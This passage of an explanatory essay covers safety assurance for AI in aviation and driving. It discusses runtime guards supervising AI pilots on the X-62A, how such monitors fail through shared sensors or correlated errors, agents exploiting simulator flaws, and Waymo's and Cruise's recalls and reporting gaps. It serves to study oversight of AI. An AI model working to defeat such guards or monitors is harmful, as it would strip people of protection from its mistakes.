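Researchers have found a partial way around this. In one set of problems, a network steers an aircraft along a taxiway using a camera. The designers attached a second network that generates the camera's view from four numbers: the aircraft's sideways position, its heading, and two that vary the surroundings. A solver can then cover every combination of the four numbers. But the resulting proof applies only to the generated images, and someone still has to show that the real taxiway looks like them.

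The operating conditions are also hard to write down. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, observe that the range of a single quantity may be obvious, but how quantities depend on each other can be almost impossible to define beforehand, particularly if weather is involved. They propose deriving the conditions from recorded data, so that a new situation counts as within them if it is similar enough to recorded situations. This could help a monitor recognise unfamiliar conditions, but engineers cannot use it to identify a hazard that nobody has recorded.

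Even for ACAS Xu, the proofs assume correct inputs. The system Christensen and colleagues describe relies on both aircraft carrying equipment that broadcasts their positions. If a broadcast is wrong, a fully verified network will give advice that suits the reported position rather than the real one, much as MCAS acted on a false angle-of-attack reading.

### Learning assurance

Existing aviation standards are designed for software that developers write from requirements. Under DO-178C, developers must trace software to its requirements, but they cannot do this for a neural network's parameters, which come from data.

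EASA has therefore introduced learning assurance, which moves much of the scrutiny from the code to the data and the training. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) describes it as all the actions that give enough confidence that developers have found and corrected the errors in the learning process, so that the learned component performs as required.

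Engineers often draw conventional development as a V. They go down the left side from requirements to detailed design, and up the right side from testing small parts to testing the whole. EASA's version is W-shaped, because it adds a second descent and ascent for the learned component. For a collision avoidance network, the process would run roughly as follows:

1. Define what the system must do and the conditions in which it will fly, then set narrower conditions for the network itself. (EASA uses the term "operational design domain" only for these narrower conditions.)
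2. Collect the data and check that they are complete and representative of those conditions.
3. Plan the training and train the network.
4. Verify the trained network against its requirements.
5. Convert it into a form that runs on the aircraft's computer, and verify it again, because the conversion may have changed its behaviour.
6. Integrate it with the rest of the system and test the whole.

One of EASA's objectives is to bound how much worse the network might do on new inputs than on its training inputs. EASA acknowledges that the bounds available from statistical theory are usually too loose to be useful for large networks. Christensen and colleagues argue that a safety net meets the objective with a bound of zero, since it has no errors in the table. This holds only if the domain is limited to the table's entries and excludes the gaps between them. A camera network has no such table,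 so its developers would have to rely on statistical bounds.

Werner and colleagues point out that EASA sets objectives without specifying the tools or methods for meeting them. Christensen and colleagues cite earlier research that found the W-shaped process insufficient on its own and favoured more frequent cycles of development and testing. So far, developers have shown that conventional assurance can cover some learned systems, such as one that recognises runway signs, up to level C. A wrong collision advisory could be catastrophic, which would require level A.

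### The rules in Europe and the United States

EASA sorts AI systems into three levels. Level 1 systems assist people, level 2 systems work with them as part of a team, and level 3 systems make and carry out decisions themselves.

EASA published its first proposed rules on AI, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025. They cover levels 1 and 2, and set general standards for AI assurance, human factors and ethics. EASA wrote them in response to the European Union's AI Act and expects them to maintain the current level of safety. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported in September that the comment period had closed in March and that EASA had not yet published its responses. A second proposal will apply the general standards to particular areas of aviation. In *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, EASA plans to change several sets of regulations, including those on aircraft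 design, maintenance, drones, pilot licensing and air traffic control.

Ryan describes a cockpit system that helps a crew organise information and compare options in an emergency or other difficult decision. Its maker says "the pilot remains the decision-maker". Keeping a pilot in charge reduces the risk only if the pilot has time to notice bad advice and reject it. The plan for the simplified collision avoidance systems also relies on the pilot to judge whether an advisory is safe before following it, but the pilot may have only seconds. Such a plan can fail badly, as Boeing's did when it assumed pilots would respond to MCAS faster than they did.

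In June 2026 EASA released a new version of the concept paper behind the proposed rules. The paper now covers level 3, which EASA calls advanced automation, and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. EASA says these uses could lead to operations where the human user is remote or absent. The paper is still guidance in development, and the proposed rules do not yet extend to level 3.

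Industry groups are writing a standard, known as ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe, that would give developers a common process for certifying AI in aviation products. In November 2025, Werner and colleagues expected it to be first published in 2026. In August 2026, Christensen and colleagues still described it as forthcoming.

The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) distinguishes learned AI, which developers freeze before it enters service, from learning AI, which keeps changing in use. A solver's proof and a fallback table each apply to one set of network parameters. If the network keeps learning, it could make new mistakes that neither covers, and engineers would have to repeat the checks after every change.

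The FAA also plans to proceed incrementally, starting with low-risk uses and applying the experience to riskier ones. This partly resembles iterative release, but it limits how severe the first failures are, whereas a staged software release mainly limits how many people they affect. The experience will show whether regulators and developers can catch errors in data and training. It will be much less useful for estimating how often a particular network would fail in a more dangerous job. If a network predicts for years when engine parts will wear out and never makes a serious mistake, its record supports confidence in the process used to develop it, but a collision avoidance network still needs its own evidence.

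## AI pilots in the X-62A test aircraft

A safety net can correct a collision avoidance network because a table lists the right answers. No such table exists for a dogfight, and nobody can prove how a network trained to fight one will behave. The US Air Force has still let AI fly a fighter with people aboard, and its engineers have sometimes changed the AI and flown it again within hours. They could do this because much older and simpler software takes control from the AI when the aircraft approaches a limit.

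### Dogfights over Edwards

The X-62A VISTA is a two-seat F-16 modified to imitate the handling of other aircraft. It belongs to the Air Force Test Pilot School at Edwards Air Force Base in California. DARPA, the US military's advanced research agency, used it for Air Combat Evolution, a programme meant to build trust in AI for air combat. The programme began with simulated dogfights. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (2021) describes an AI agent that learned by trial and error, beat a graduate of the Air Force's F-16 weapons instructor course 5–0, and came second in the tournament.

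In December 2022, AI agents flew the real aircraft 12 times in 16 days, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory. Engineers could replace one team's agent with another's in minutes. They could also update an agent using data from a flight and fly the new version within hours.

Kohler (2024) reports in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* that the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights, or nearly 5,000 lines a flight. In this industry, changing one line can reopen a hazard analysis. The flights led up to dogfights against a crewed F-16 in September 2023. The AI defended first and then attacked nose to nose, and the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles an hour. If that was their closing speed, they were little more than a second apart. Safety pilots aboard the X-62A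 could disengage the AI but never had to during the dogfights.

In addition to the pilots, The Air Current describes a system of "safety trips" that monitors more than 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches one, the system disengages the experimental software, stabilises the aircraft and gives control to the safety pilot. Engineers proved the system in the late 1990s, and the school did not change it when upgrading the aircraft for AI. Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, called the AI agents "completely unproven robots" but said that every test had been "low risk", meaning no riskier than normal F-16 flying.

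The AI's own record could not have justified that rating. Even if the software never changed between flights, 21 flights without an accident are consistent with an accident rate as high as about 13 percent per flight. Gray's confidence had to come mainly from the safety trips and the pilots. Kohler does not say how often the trips disengaged the AI.

A crash would still have been deadly and irreversible. But the safety trips lower *p* in the estimate *p* × *n* × *T* by catching the AI's mistakes before they become crashes, whereas a staged release lowers *n*. The programme also exposed only a few people, most of them test pilots who knew the risk.

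### Simplex

Engineers call this general approach runtime assurance. Its best-known form is the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha described in a 2001 paper called "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". Crenshaw (2008), whose doctoral committee Sha chaired, explains it as a way to combine two algorithms so that the system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes its parts, which work together as follows:

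1. The complex controller, here the AI, proposes a command. Nobody has to have fully verified it.
2. A monitor checks the state of the aircraft for a coming violation of a safety limit.
3. A backup controller, simple enough to verify, continuously works out a safe response.
4. A switch sends either the AI's command or the backup's to the aircraft, according to a fixed rule.

The hard part is deciding when to switch to the backup. *Certified Control* (2021), which proposes a related design for self-driving cars, explains that engineers first define the safe states, such as every state above a minimum altitude. Within these they find a smaller recovery region, the states from which the backup can always regain control without leaving the safe ones. The backup takes over when the system reaches the edge of the recovery region.

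### Why an altitude guard must act early

*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes tests in which the X-62A had to stay above 18,700 feet. A guard that acts only when the aircraft reaches that altitude will fail, because a diving aircraft cannot level off instantly.

Their simplified equations for flight with the wings level show how much room the guard needs. Let *V* be the speed, *θ* the angle of the flight path above the horizon, *g* the acceleration due to gravity, and *N* the load factor, which is 4 when a pilot "pulls 4 g". Then

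rate of climb = V sin θ

rate of change of θ = (g/V)(N − cos θ).

Dividing the first equation by the second gives the change in height for each small change in angle. Adding these up from a dive of *d* degrees to level flight gives

height lost = (V²/g) × ln[(N − cos d)/(N − 1)].

Suppose the aircraft flies at a steady 800 feet a second (about 545 miles an hour), and the backup pulls 4 g after a delay of one second.

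| Dive angle | Height lost during the delay | Height lost in the pull-up | Guard must act by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10° | 139 ft | 100 ft | 18,939 ft |
| 30° | 400 ft | 868 ft | 19,968 ft |
| 60° | 693 ft | 3,064 ft | 22,457 ft |

An aircraft at 20,000 feet is above the floor, and this backup can easily keep it there in a 10-degree dive but not in a 60-degree dive. The guard therefore has to check speed and angle as well as altitude. If it checks ten times a second, it must also allow for the worst the AI could do before the next check, such as steepening the dive.

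Suppose the aircraft starts inside the recovery region, and the guard lets the AI keep control only if the aircraft is certain to be inside the region at the next check. Otherwise the backup takes over, and by definition it can keep the aircraft above the floor from anywhere in the region. The aircraft therefore never goes below 18,700 feet, whatever the AI does. Because this argument holds for any AI, engineers can retrain the AI overnight without repeating the argument, but they would have to repeat it if they changed the aircraft, the sensors or the backup.

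The guard will sometimes intervene unnecessarily, when the AI was about to pull up anyway. Engineers can reduce these interventions by calculating the recovery region more exactly, but this may require too much computing to do in flight. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) notes that a fixed, simplified region takes little computing to check but makes the guard overcautious.

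Singletary and colleagues tested their guard in September 2024 with a human pilot in place of the AI. They didn't use an abrupt switch. As the aircraft approached a limit, the guard mixed the two commands:

command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup's command.

λ rises from close to 0 far from the limit, where the pilot has control, to 1 at the limit, where the backup has control. In 14 test scenarios over five flights, pilots tried to break limits on altitude, location and load factor. The aircraft stayed above the floor. However, the guard began to act well before it needed to, and the aircraft bobbed up and down when the pilot kept pushing towards the floor.

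The load factor slightly exceeded its 4 g limit. The guard never commanded more than 4 g, but the real controls responded in a more complicated way than the equations assume. The equations also treat the aircraft as a single point and ignore wind. Engineers can prove that a guard works for a simplified aircraft, but they need flight tests and safety margins to account for how the real one differs.

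### The tests since the dogfights

In May 2024 an AI-controlled F-16 carried Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall at more than 550 miles an hour while pursuing a crewed jet, as Copp reported in *AI-controlled fighter jet takes Air Force secretary on historic ride* (2024). Combat would require the AI to use real-world sensors and face uncooperative opponents, but *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) noted that the X-62A had done neither.

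The Air Force has since tested AI agents with an infrared sensor. In April 2026, the agents used it to intercept airborne targets 27 times over eight flights, according to D'Urso (2026) in *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod*. The Aviationist (2026) reported that Lockheed Martin took only hours to train an agent to evade missiles, using billions of simulated missions. Test pilots also gave feedback on software that compares an agent's behaviour in flight with its behaviour in simulation. A mismatch could warn engineers that the agent had learned to exploit something unrealistic in the simulator.

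AI now also flies standard F-16s. In July 2026, DARPA (2026) announced flights of F-16s fitted with a kit that lets the pilot change between human and AI control with a switch. The kit leaves the aircraft's core software unchanged. DARPA plans to test several AI agents together, and eventually wants pilots to command teams of uncrewed aircraft. A guard on an uncrewed aircraft cannot hand control to a safety pilot in the cockpit, so its backup would have to stabilise the aircraft and then fly it home or bring it down safely.

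### Safe AI or safe use of AI

Winther and Fredriksen (2025), in *Safe AI vs Safe use of AI*, argue that engineers often try to make an AI safe when they only need to use it safely. Bloomfield and Rushby similarly distinguish two perspectives. From the trustworthiness perspective, developers seek assurance for the AI itself, through careful training, testing and internal safeguards. From the dependability perspective, developers trust the AI as little as possible and surround it with simpler components that they can assure.

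Bloomfield and Rushby favour dependability because they think neither testing nor analysis can justify enough confidence in a learned component. A guard has to check only the situations that arise, so engineers no longer have to show that the AI behaves safely in every possible situation.

Bloomfield and Rushby treat the two perspectives as ends of a spectrum. Engineers can give an AI some credit for good training and still guard it. The protection the guard must provide then depends on how much credit the safety case gives the AI.

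Winther and Fredriksen show how the design of the whole system changes what engineers have to prove. Suppose a chemical plant already has an independent safety system that shuts it down in an emergency. If engineers add an AI controller, they need to show that it cannot interfere with the safety system. An AI that performs poorly might then cause too many shutdowns, which is expensive but not dangerous. The engineers can reduce these shutdowns by adding a monitor that returns control to the old controller when the AI performs poorly.

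A plant without a separate shutdown system depends on the monitor and the old controller for its safety. The engineers then have to support three claims:

- The monitor will hand over control before the plant becomes unsafe.
- The old controller can keep the plant safe from that point.
- Neither the AI nor the monitor can prevent the old controller from doing so.

Whether this works depends on how quickly the controlled system can become unsafe. A tank that takes an hour to overheat leaves far more time than an aircraft in a steep dive.

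Winther and Fredriksen say that the AI could keep learning in use, because the guard makes no assumptions about how it works. That is true if the guard is perfect. But suppose the guard fails once in every 10,000 times it is needed. If the AI needs it once every 1,000 hours, the system has an accident about every 10 million hours. If the AI then learns something that makes it need the guard every 10 hours, the system has an accident about every 100,000 hours with the same guard.

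Developers therefore still have to test each version of the AI, but a good guard makes the testing feasible. About 3,000 hours without an intervention would support a limit of one intervention per 1,000 hours, whereas testing the accident rate directly would take 30 million hours. Developers can combine prior analysis with iterative release by analysing the guard before release and using tests and staged release to measure how often it intervenes. They must also check that a new version doesn't get into situations that the guard handles less well.

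A guard can also cause accidents if it intervenes at the wrong time, as MCAS did. And if an altitude guard and the AI it supervises use the same faulty altimeter, the guard may fail to stop the AI from flying the aircraft into the ground.

### A guard that has to see

An altitude guard needs only a few measurements, but a car's guard needs the positions of pedestrians, which the car usually finds with AI. The guard may use simple arithmetic to check whether the car can stop in time, but that check will leave out any pedestrian the AI has missed.

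Some carmakers rely on the human driver as the guard. Winther and Fredriksen suggest conventional technology instead, such as radar or lidar (which measures distances with laser light) and simple rules for avoiding collisions. A cable in the road could keep the car in its lane. AI could then make the ride smoother without being responsible for safety. A cable might suit a bus route, but laying one under every street would take a huge amount of work.

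Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that a simple braking system can do enough. They cite a study that sorted human drivers' accidents into 37 categories, only some of which are forward collisions. The American Automobile Association found that existing automatic emergency brakes were somewhat effective against rear-end collisions but did nothing to prevent side collisions at intersections. Those brakes met a weaker standard than the one US cars must meet by September 2029. A simple system may also brake hard for a cardboard box that the car could safely drive over.

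Uber's fatal crash in Tempe shows why better perception is also difficult to assure. The car detected Elaine Herzberg, who was walking a bicycle across the road, 5.6 seconds before it hit her. Its radar first classified her as a vehicle. Its lidar then classified her as "other", and the classification kept changing between vehicle, "other", bicycle and "unknown". The system never correctly predicted her path. A guard relying on the same perception data would have had the same problem.

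One proposed remedy is to give the guard its own sensors, or at least different perception software. The guard can use a simpler picture than the main system, because it can treat cyclists and pedestrians alike as objects and keep the car well clear of them. But the two systems will sometimes disagree, and if the guard brakes every time, the car may become unusable or cause crashes behind it. Combining the two pictures avoids this, but Uber's car combined its sensor data badly.

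Engineers can also narrow the operating conditions. An autonomous shuttle on its own isolated track needs much less perception than one on a public street. For ordinary cars, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest dividing the conditions into small "micro-ODDs", each with its own guard. In slow traffic, the guard might use radar and emergency braking. On a highway, it might use cameras and conventional software to detect objects further ahead, and reduce speed. The system must then reliably recognise which conditions the car is in. That may be easier than recognising everything on the road, but a mistake would select the wrong guard.

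Bloomfield and Rushby's preferred designs use layers. The main AI drives, and a second AI checks its plans for safety. A conventionally engineered emergency system acts if both fail. If the main AI plans to drive over a box, the second AI might change lanes as a precaution so that the emergency system doesn't have to brake. Engineers need only modest confidence in the second AI, because it is there to keep crude emergency interventions rare, and the strong safety claim depends on the emergency system.

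### Two systems that fail together

A second AI system adds less protection than multiplying the two failure rates suggests if both systems tend to fail in the same encounters. Suppose each system misses a pedestrian once in 10,000 encounters. If their failures are independent, both will miss the same pedestrian only once in 100 million encounters. But if one encounter in 100,000 is so unusual that both systems always fail, they will fail together at least once in 100,000 encounters, about 1,000 times as often. These unusual encounters would account for only a tenth of each system's failures, so each system would still appear to fail about once in 10,000 encounters. A test of 10,000 encounters would have only about a 10 percent chance of including one of these cases.

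Different sensors and training data should help, but some situations are hard for almost any system. In San Francisco, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a self-driving Cruise taxi, which dragged her for several yards. Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that any test set would have included this. They also warn that developers don't seem to run out of such cases as they work through them.

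Developers could test the two systems together, but they would need about 300 million encounters without a joint failure to support a claim that joint failures occur in no more than one in 100 million. Proving that the systems fail independently therefore poses the same problem that testing could not solve for a single system. Bloomfield and Rushby think engineers can justify modest confidence in independence and can detect signs that it is missing. That may be enough to show that a second AI system will make emergency braking rare, but not to justify replacing the emergency system, even though current emergency systems can do little about a car coming from the side.

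## Waymo's staged expansion and software recalls

Nobody has yet built a simple guard that keeps a car safe on ordinary streets, so a company that wants to remove the driver needs other evidence of safety. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, combines prior analysis and iterative release. It argues in a safety case that its software is ready, then adds riders, cities and types of road in steps. On city streets its cars have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers do. But they have passed stopped school buses and driven into closed freeway lanes, and in both cases incidents continued after Waymo installed a fix.

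### How Waymo approves a release

Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, describes an expansion process that includes closed-course trials and phased testing on public roads. In more detail, the steps are roughly these:

1. Engineers run the software in simulation, where a crash hurts nobody.
2. They test the car on a closed course.
3. They test it on public roads with a trained driver behind the wheel.
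4. They remove the driver and let employees ride.
5. They let the public ride.
6. They repeat much of this for a new city or a new type of road.

Waymo employees began riding on freeways in Phoenix in early 2024, and public freeway rides began in November 2025. A year later, Waymo allowed its cars on freeways in five of its 13 operating areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026).

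These steps limit the number of people exposed. They also mean that a trained driver can stop a mistake from becoming a crash and that employees know they are taking part in a test, although the pedestrians around them have not agreed to it.

Each new version of the software also has to pass an internal review. On its safety hub, a public website of crash data, Waymo says it checks each candidate version's vehicle architecture, driving behaviour and operations against acceptance criteria. For collision avoidance, it compares the software with an unimpaired human driver who is watching the danger, a much higher standard than the average driver. Waymo has also reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started it, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver.

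The safety case must then show that this whole process rules out unreasonable risk. The hub does not include the pass marks, so outsiders cannot tell how narrowly a version passed. No federal regulator approves each version before release, because US manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

### What 271 million miles can settle

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo's Safety Impact Hub compares their crashes on surface streets with those of human drivers in the same areas, counting crashes regardless of who was at fault.

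| Outcome | Waymo, crashes per million miles | Human drivers, crashes per million miles | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |

The human figures come from police reports and mileage estimates for the counties where Waymo operates. Waymo leaves out freeways and gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. It also raises the human rate for "any reported injury" because an estimated 32 percent of injury crashes are never reported to the police. Without this adjustment, the reduction would still be about 74 percent.

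The percentages imply that Waymo had three crashes with a serious injury or death, where human drivers would have had about 58. Waymo's statistical method for crash rates gives a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 0.6 to 8.8 crashes, so the true reduction is probably between 85 and 99 percent.

Waymo classifies these crashes from police reports and marks a case "unknown" if it cannot get the report in time. There are so few of these crashes that if five unknown cases turned out to be serious, the reduction would drop from 95 to 86 percent.

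Waymo's own researchers developed the method and published it in peer-reviewed journals. Anyone can download the data and repeat the calculation, but they have to trust Waymo's mileage figures. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, published by IIHS, a research institute funded by US insurers, notes that companies must report crashes but not miles. Waymo volunteers its mileage and other companies do not, so nobody can calculate the others' crash rates. Hawkins (2026) reports that some safety advocates consider even Waymo's data incomplete.

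The newer age of Waymo's cars explains little of the difference in injury claims between Waymo and human drivers. The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared insurance claims over 25 million miles and found that Waymo had 92 percent fewer bodily injury claims than drivers overall and 90 percent fewer than drivers of recent models.

The human average used to judge Waymo's safety includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones. That is the right comparison for a city that wants to know whether robotaxis make its streets safer, but it is less useful to a passenger whose alternative is a sober taxi driver. Waymo says there are no public data for comparing its cars with such drivers.

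Waymo's cars have not yet driven enough miles to show whether they cause fewer deaths than human drivers, so Waymo does not report deaths separately. At the US average of about 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles, about three deaths would be expected in 271 million miles. Even with no deaths, that distance would fall just short of the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated would be needed. The record includes one death if it counts crashes that Waymo's cars did not cause, as the other figures do. In January 2025 a speeding car in San Francisco hit a group of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person in one of the others. One death in 271 million miles is consistent with a rate as high as 1.7 per 100 million. Waymo's cars probably do reduce deaths, but this is an inference from the fall in serious injuries.

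The total also combines many versions of the software, because each version alone has too few miles for firm conclusions. The US car safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), put the fleet's pace in October 2025 at about two million miles a week in *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). At that pace, it would take seven weeks without a serious crash to show, with 95 percent confidence, that a new version was no worse than human drivers at avoiding such crashes. It would take more than two and a half years to show the same for deaths, and Waymo replaces its software much more often than that.

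### A fault that caused no crashes

Waymo's software has a rule for moving its cars out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. In mid-September 2025 the company gave most of the fleet a new software version, which changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. After the update, the software classified some cars that had stopped for a school bus as blocking it, and they drove on while the bus's lights were still flashing. Waymo explained this in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which notified NHTSA of the defect.

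The rule was harmless until the predictions changed. Aviation engineers use change impact analysis to find side effects like this, where a new component makes an old one dangerous. Waymo evidently missed this one in its review before release.

Waymo dates the first known event to September 22, the same day that one of its cars in Atlanta stopped for a school bus and then drove around the front of it, near children who were getting off. NHTSA opened an investigation on October 17 after a media report. The agency reasoned that because Waymo's fleet drove two million miles a week, its cars had probably done this before.

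By then Waymo's engineers were investigating a rise in such events, and they found the cause in October. On October 30 a safety committee decided to send out a fix without waiting for the next scheduled release, and Waymo sent it to the fleet in increments between November 5 and November 17. No car had hit anyone, but police or school authorities had issued 12 citations that Waymo linked to the fault.

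Waymo's correction came eight weeks after the first known event, compared with slightly more than two years after the Lion Air crash for MCAS. But the fleet drove about 16 million miles in those eight weeks, and children were most exposed to the danger. Crash statistics would not have revealed the problem before a collision, and even if a car had hit a child, the 95 percent reduction in the table would barely have changed.

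### The recall and the recall query

On December 2, Waymo's safety board decided to conduct a recall after looking at how often human drivers pass school buses illegally. Waymo filed the recall on December 10 for 3,067 vehicles. It owned all of them and had already updated them, so the recall required no further repairs. The recall was useful because it put the fault, and Waymo's claim to have fixed it, on the public record.

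The Austin school district had asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while children were going to and from school. On November 24, Topka (2025) emailed the company on NHTSA's behalf to ask whether it would comply (*School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo declined to keep its cars off the road, saying its software fixes were sufficient (Axios, *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, 2025). The district disagreed and reported another violation on December 1 (CBT News, *Waymo issues software recall after 19 illegal school-bus passings in Texas*). By late January it had counted 23 violations (Education Week, 2026).

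Of the events in the Waymo story, this one shows most clearly who agreed to the risk. The district, speaking for the children, asked for a precaution that would have meant a few hours less business a day for Waymo. Waymo refused, relying on a repair that had been in service for less than three weeks.

One of the later incidents had a different cause. On the morning of January 12, 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin stopped correctly for a school bus. It then sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary NTSB report, describes this sequence. Five other vehicles passed the same bus, which helps explain why Waymo's board wanted to compare its cars with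 human drivers.

Waymo's repair addressed one reason its cars passed stopped school buses, which was that the software incorrectly determined that the car was blocking the bus. The hazard had at least one other cause, so the repair could work perfectly and still leave much of the hazard in place. The assistant was also meant to be a safeguard in situations the software could not easily handle, but here the car would have been safer without the assistant's input.

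On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query (RQ26006) into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. NHTSA had identified "a large number of reported incidents", according to the notice quoted in Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted* (2026). "A majority" of them happened after November 17, 2025, when Waymo said it had finished the update. NHTSA will examine whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Waymo replied that it had made "significant improvements" around school buses and had "received no citations since March".

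The query is not a finding, and the majority of incidents could have come after the repair even if the repair reduced their rate. The fault was in service for about nine weeks before the repair was complete, and most of a school year followed. Suppose there were 20 incidents in those nine weeks and 30 in the next 27 weeks of school. Most would have come after the repair, but the weekly rate would have halved, and the rate per mile would have fallen further because the fleet was growing. NHTSA keeps the total confidential, so outsiders cannot do this calculation with the real numbers.

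Still, halving the rate would not be much of a success, because Waymo had told the regulator that the updated software would not prioritize clearing the way over staying stopped for a school bus. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) mentions an Austin case in which a car stopped briefly, then drove on while a student was crossing the street. Waymo's statement about citations is also weaker than one about incidents, since a car can pass a bus without getting a ticket, and schools close for the summer.

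### Closed freeway lanes

The hub's comparison excludes freeways because Waymo has driven too few miles on them, and its cars have had their most persistent problem there. On April 11, 2026, a car in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into a freeway construction zone. Five more such events followed on April 19. Waymo's safety committee began meeting about them on April 20, nine days after the first. It restricted freeway driving until the company had improved how its cars got information about closures and responded to them.

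On May 18, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between traffic cones into closed lanes. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes this to the software either failing to recognise the construction zone or prioritising avoidance of another hazard. Waymo restricted freeway driving again, decided on June 8 to recall 3,871 vehicles, and began installing new software on June 16. Its cars began returning to freeways on June 25.

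Waymo's cars all run much the same software, so if one misreads a line of cones, the next car along may well misread it too. Seven human drivers would be unlikely to make the same strange mistake on the same day. The estimate *p* × *n* × *T* still gives the right average number of harms, but the harms come in clusters. A company that notices the first entry within minutes could turn the other cars away, but if it reviews events the following day, several cars will already have made the same mistake.

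The problem continued after the June repair. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from the state's freeways starting November 11, after three cars entered an active construction closure near Burlingame and another tried to pass police who were slowing traffic. The DMV cited "recurring incursions" despite corrective actions. Waymo then stopped using freeways nationwide.

Later that month Waymo issued two more recalls, covering all 4,488 of its vehicles, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). One concerned cars that did not stay stopped for police hand signals, and Waymo had already installed a remedy. The other followed 11 entries into closed freeway lanes. *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet* (Hale, 2026) reports that this second recall has no final remedy. Waymo said the closed-lane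 problem had caused no reported collisions or injuries, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*.

Waymo can shrink its operational design domain overnight, for example by staying off freeways, without changing the driving software. An aircraft maker or a chatbot company would find this kind of rollback hard to match. In spring 2026, after a recall over flooded roads, Waymo similarly tightened its weather limits and updated its maps while engineers worked on a permanent remedy. According to NHTSA records, all the affected cars had the tighter limits by April 20.

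This option also weakens one of Waymo's arguments for expanding. The company cites a RAND Corporation study that found releasing cars only slightly safer than human drivers could prevent more harm than waiting years for much safer ones. The study is a good reason not to take every Waymo off the road, but it does not justify driving past schools at dismissal time with a repair that may not work, because Waymo can give up those trips and keep the safety benefit of the rest.

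### Cruise and the missing video

Regulators can correct a company only if they know what its cars have done. They lacked that knowledge in the case of Cruise, then Waymo's main American rival. On October 2, 2023, a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco hit a pedestrian whom another car had thrown into its path. The robotaxi stopped, then tried to pull over with her trapped underneath and dragged her about 20 feet.

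Cruise staff met officials from the California DMV the next day. The DMV later said it had seen video only up to the first stop and had learned of the dragging from another agency. Cruise maintained that it had shown the whole video. A law firm that Cruise hired found that Cruise staff had tried to play the whole video, that a poor internet connection had interfered, and that nobody had told the officials what they might have missed. On October 24 the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits.

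Cruise corrected its software within weeks, recalling 950 cars in November to change how they respond after a collision, but the company did not recover. In 2024 it paid NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty for incomplete crash reports and admitted in a criminal case that it had given the agency a false report. General Motors, which owned Cruise, stopped funding its robotaxis that December.

That the car drove off without detecting the person underneath it was the most important fact for safety, and it was missing. People are very rarely thrown in front of a car, but a failure to detect someone underneath could matter after many kinds of collision. An official who saw only the first part of the video would reasonably have let the fleet keep running.

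Nothing suggests that Waymo has hidden anything comparable, but even a company that follows the reporting rules honestly can leave out some safety failures. NHTSA's standing order requires companies to report crashes, which does not cover a car that passes a school bus without hitting anyone. Waymo's monitoring caught one of the first events, but a media report prompted the investigation, and cameras on Austin's buses supplied much of the later evidence. Such evidence is less likely to exist for failures around construction crews, few of whom have cameras pointed at passing cars.

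### Assurance that continues after release

Waymo should probably have found some of these faults before release, since stopped school buses and traffic cones are ordinary sights. But no list of the situations a car could meet on a city street will ever be complete. *What's Really Different with AI?* (2025) draws on earlier work by Simon Burton and Benjamin Herd, who trace the difficulty to an environment that is complex, unpredictable and only partly known. Developers of a driverless car are therefore unsure about both the risk and how much confidence their own safety argument deserves. The paper concludes that they need diligent monitoring in the field.

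In *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy*, written for a 2026 symposium, Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025) look for ways to bring AI-based autonomous systems up to the integrity of conventional safety-critical ones. They expect that several extensions to current practice, used together, "may go some way" towards closing the gaps. If the gaps can only be partly closed, some uncertainty will remain at release, and engineers will have to update the assurance iteratively as well as the software. They would treat each incident as evidence about the safety argument for releasing the car, and ask which of its claims was wrong.

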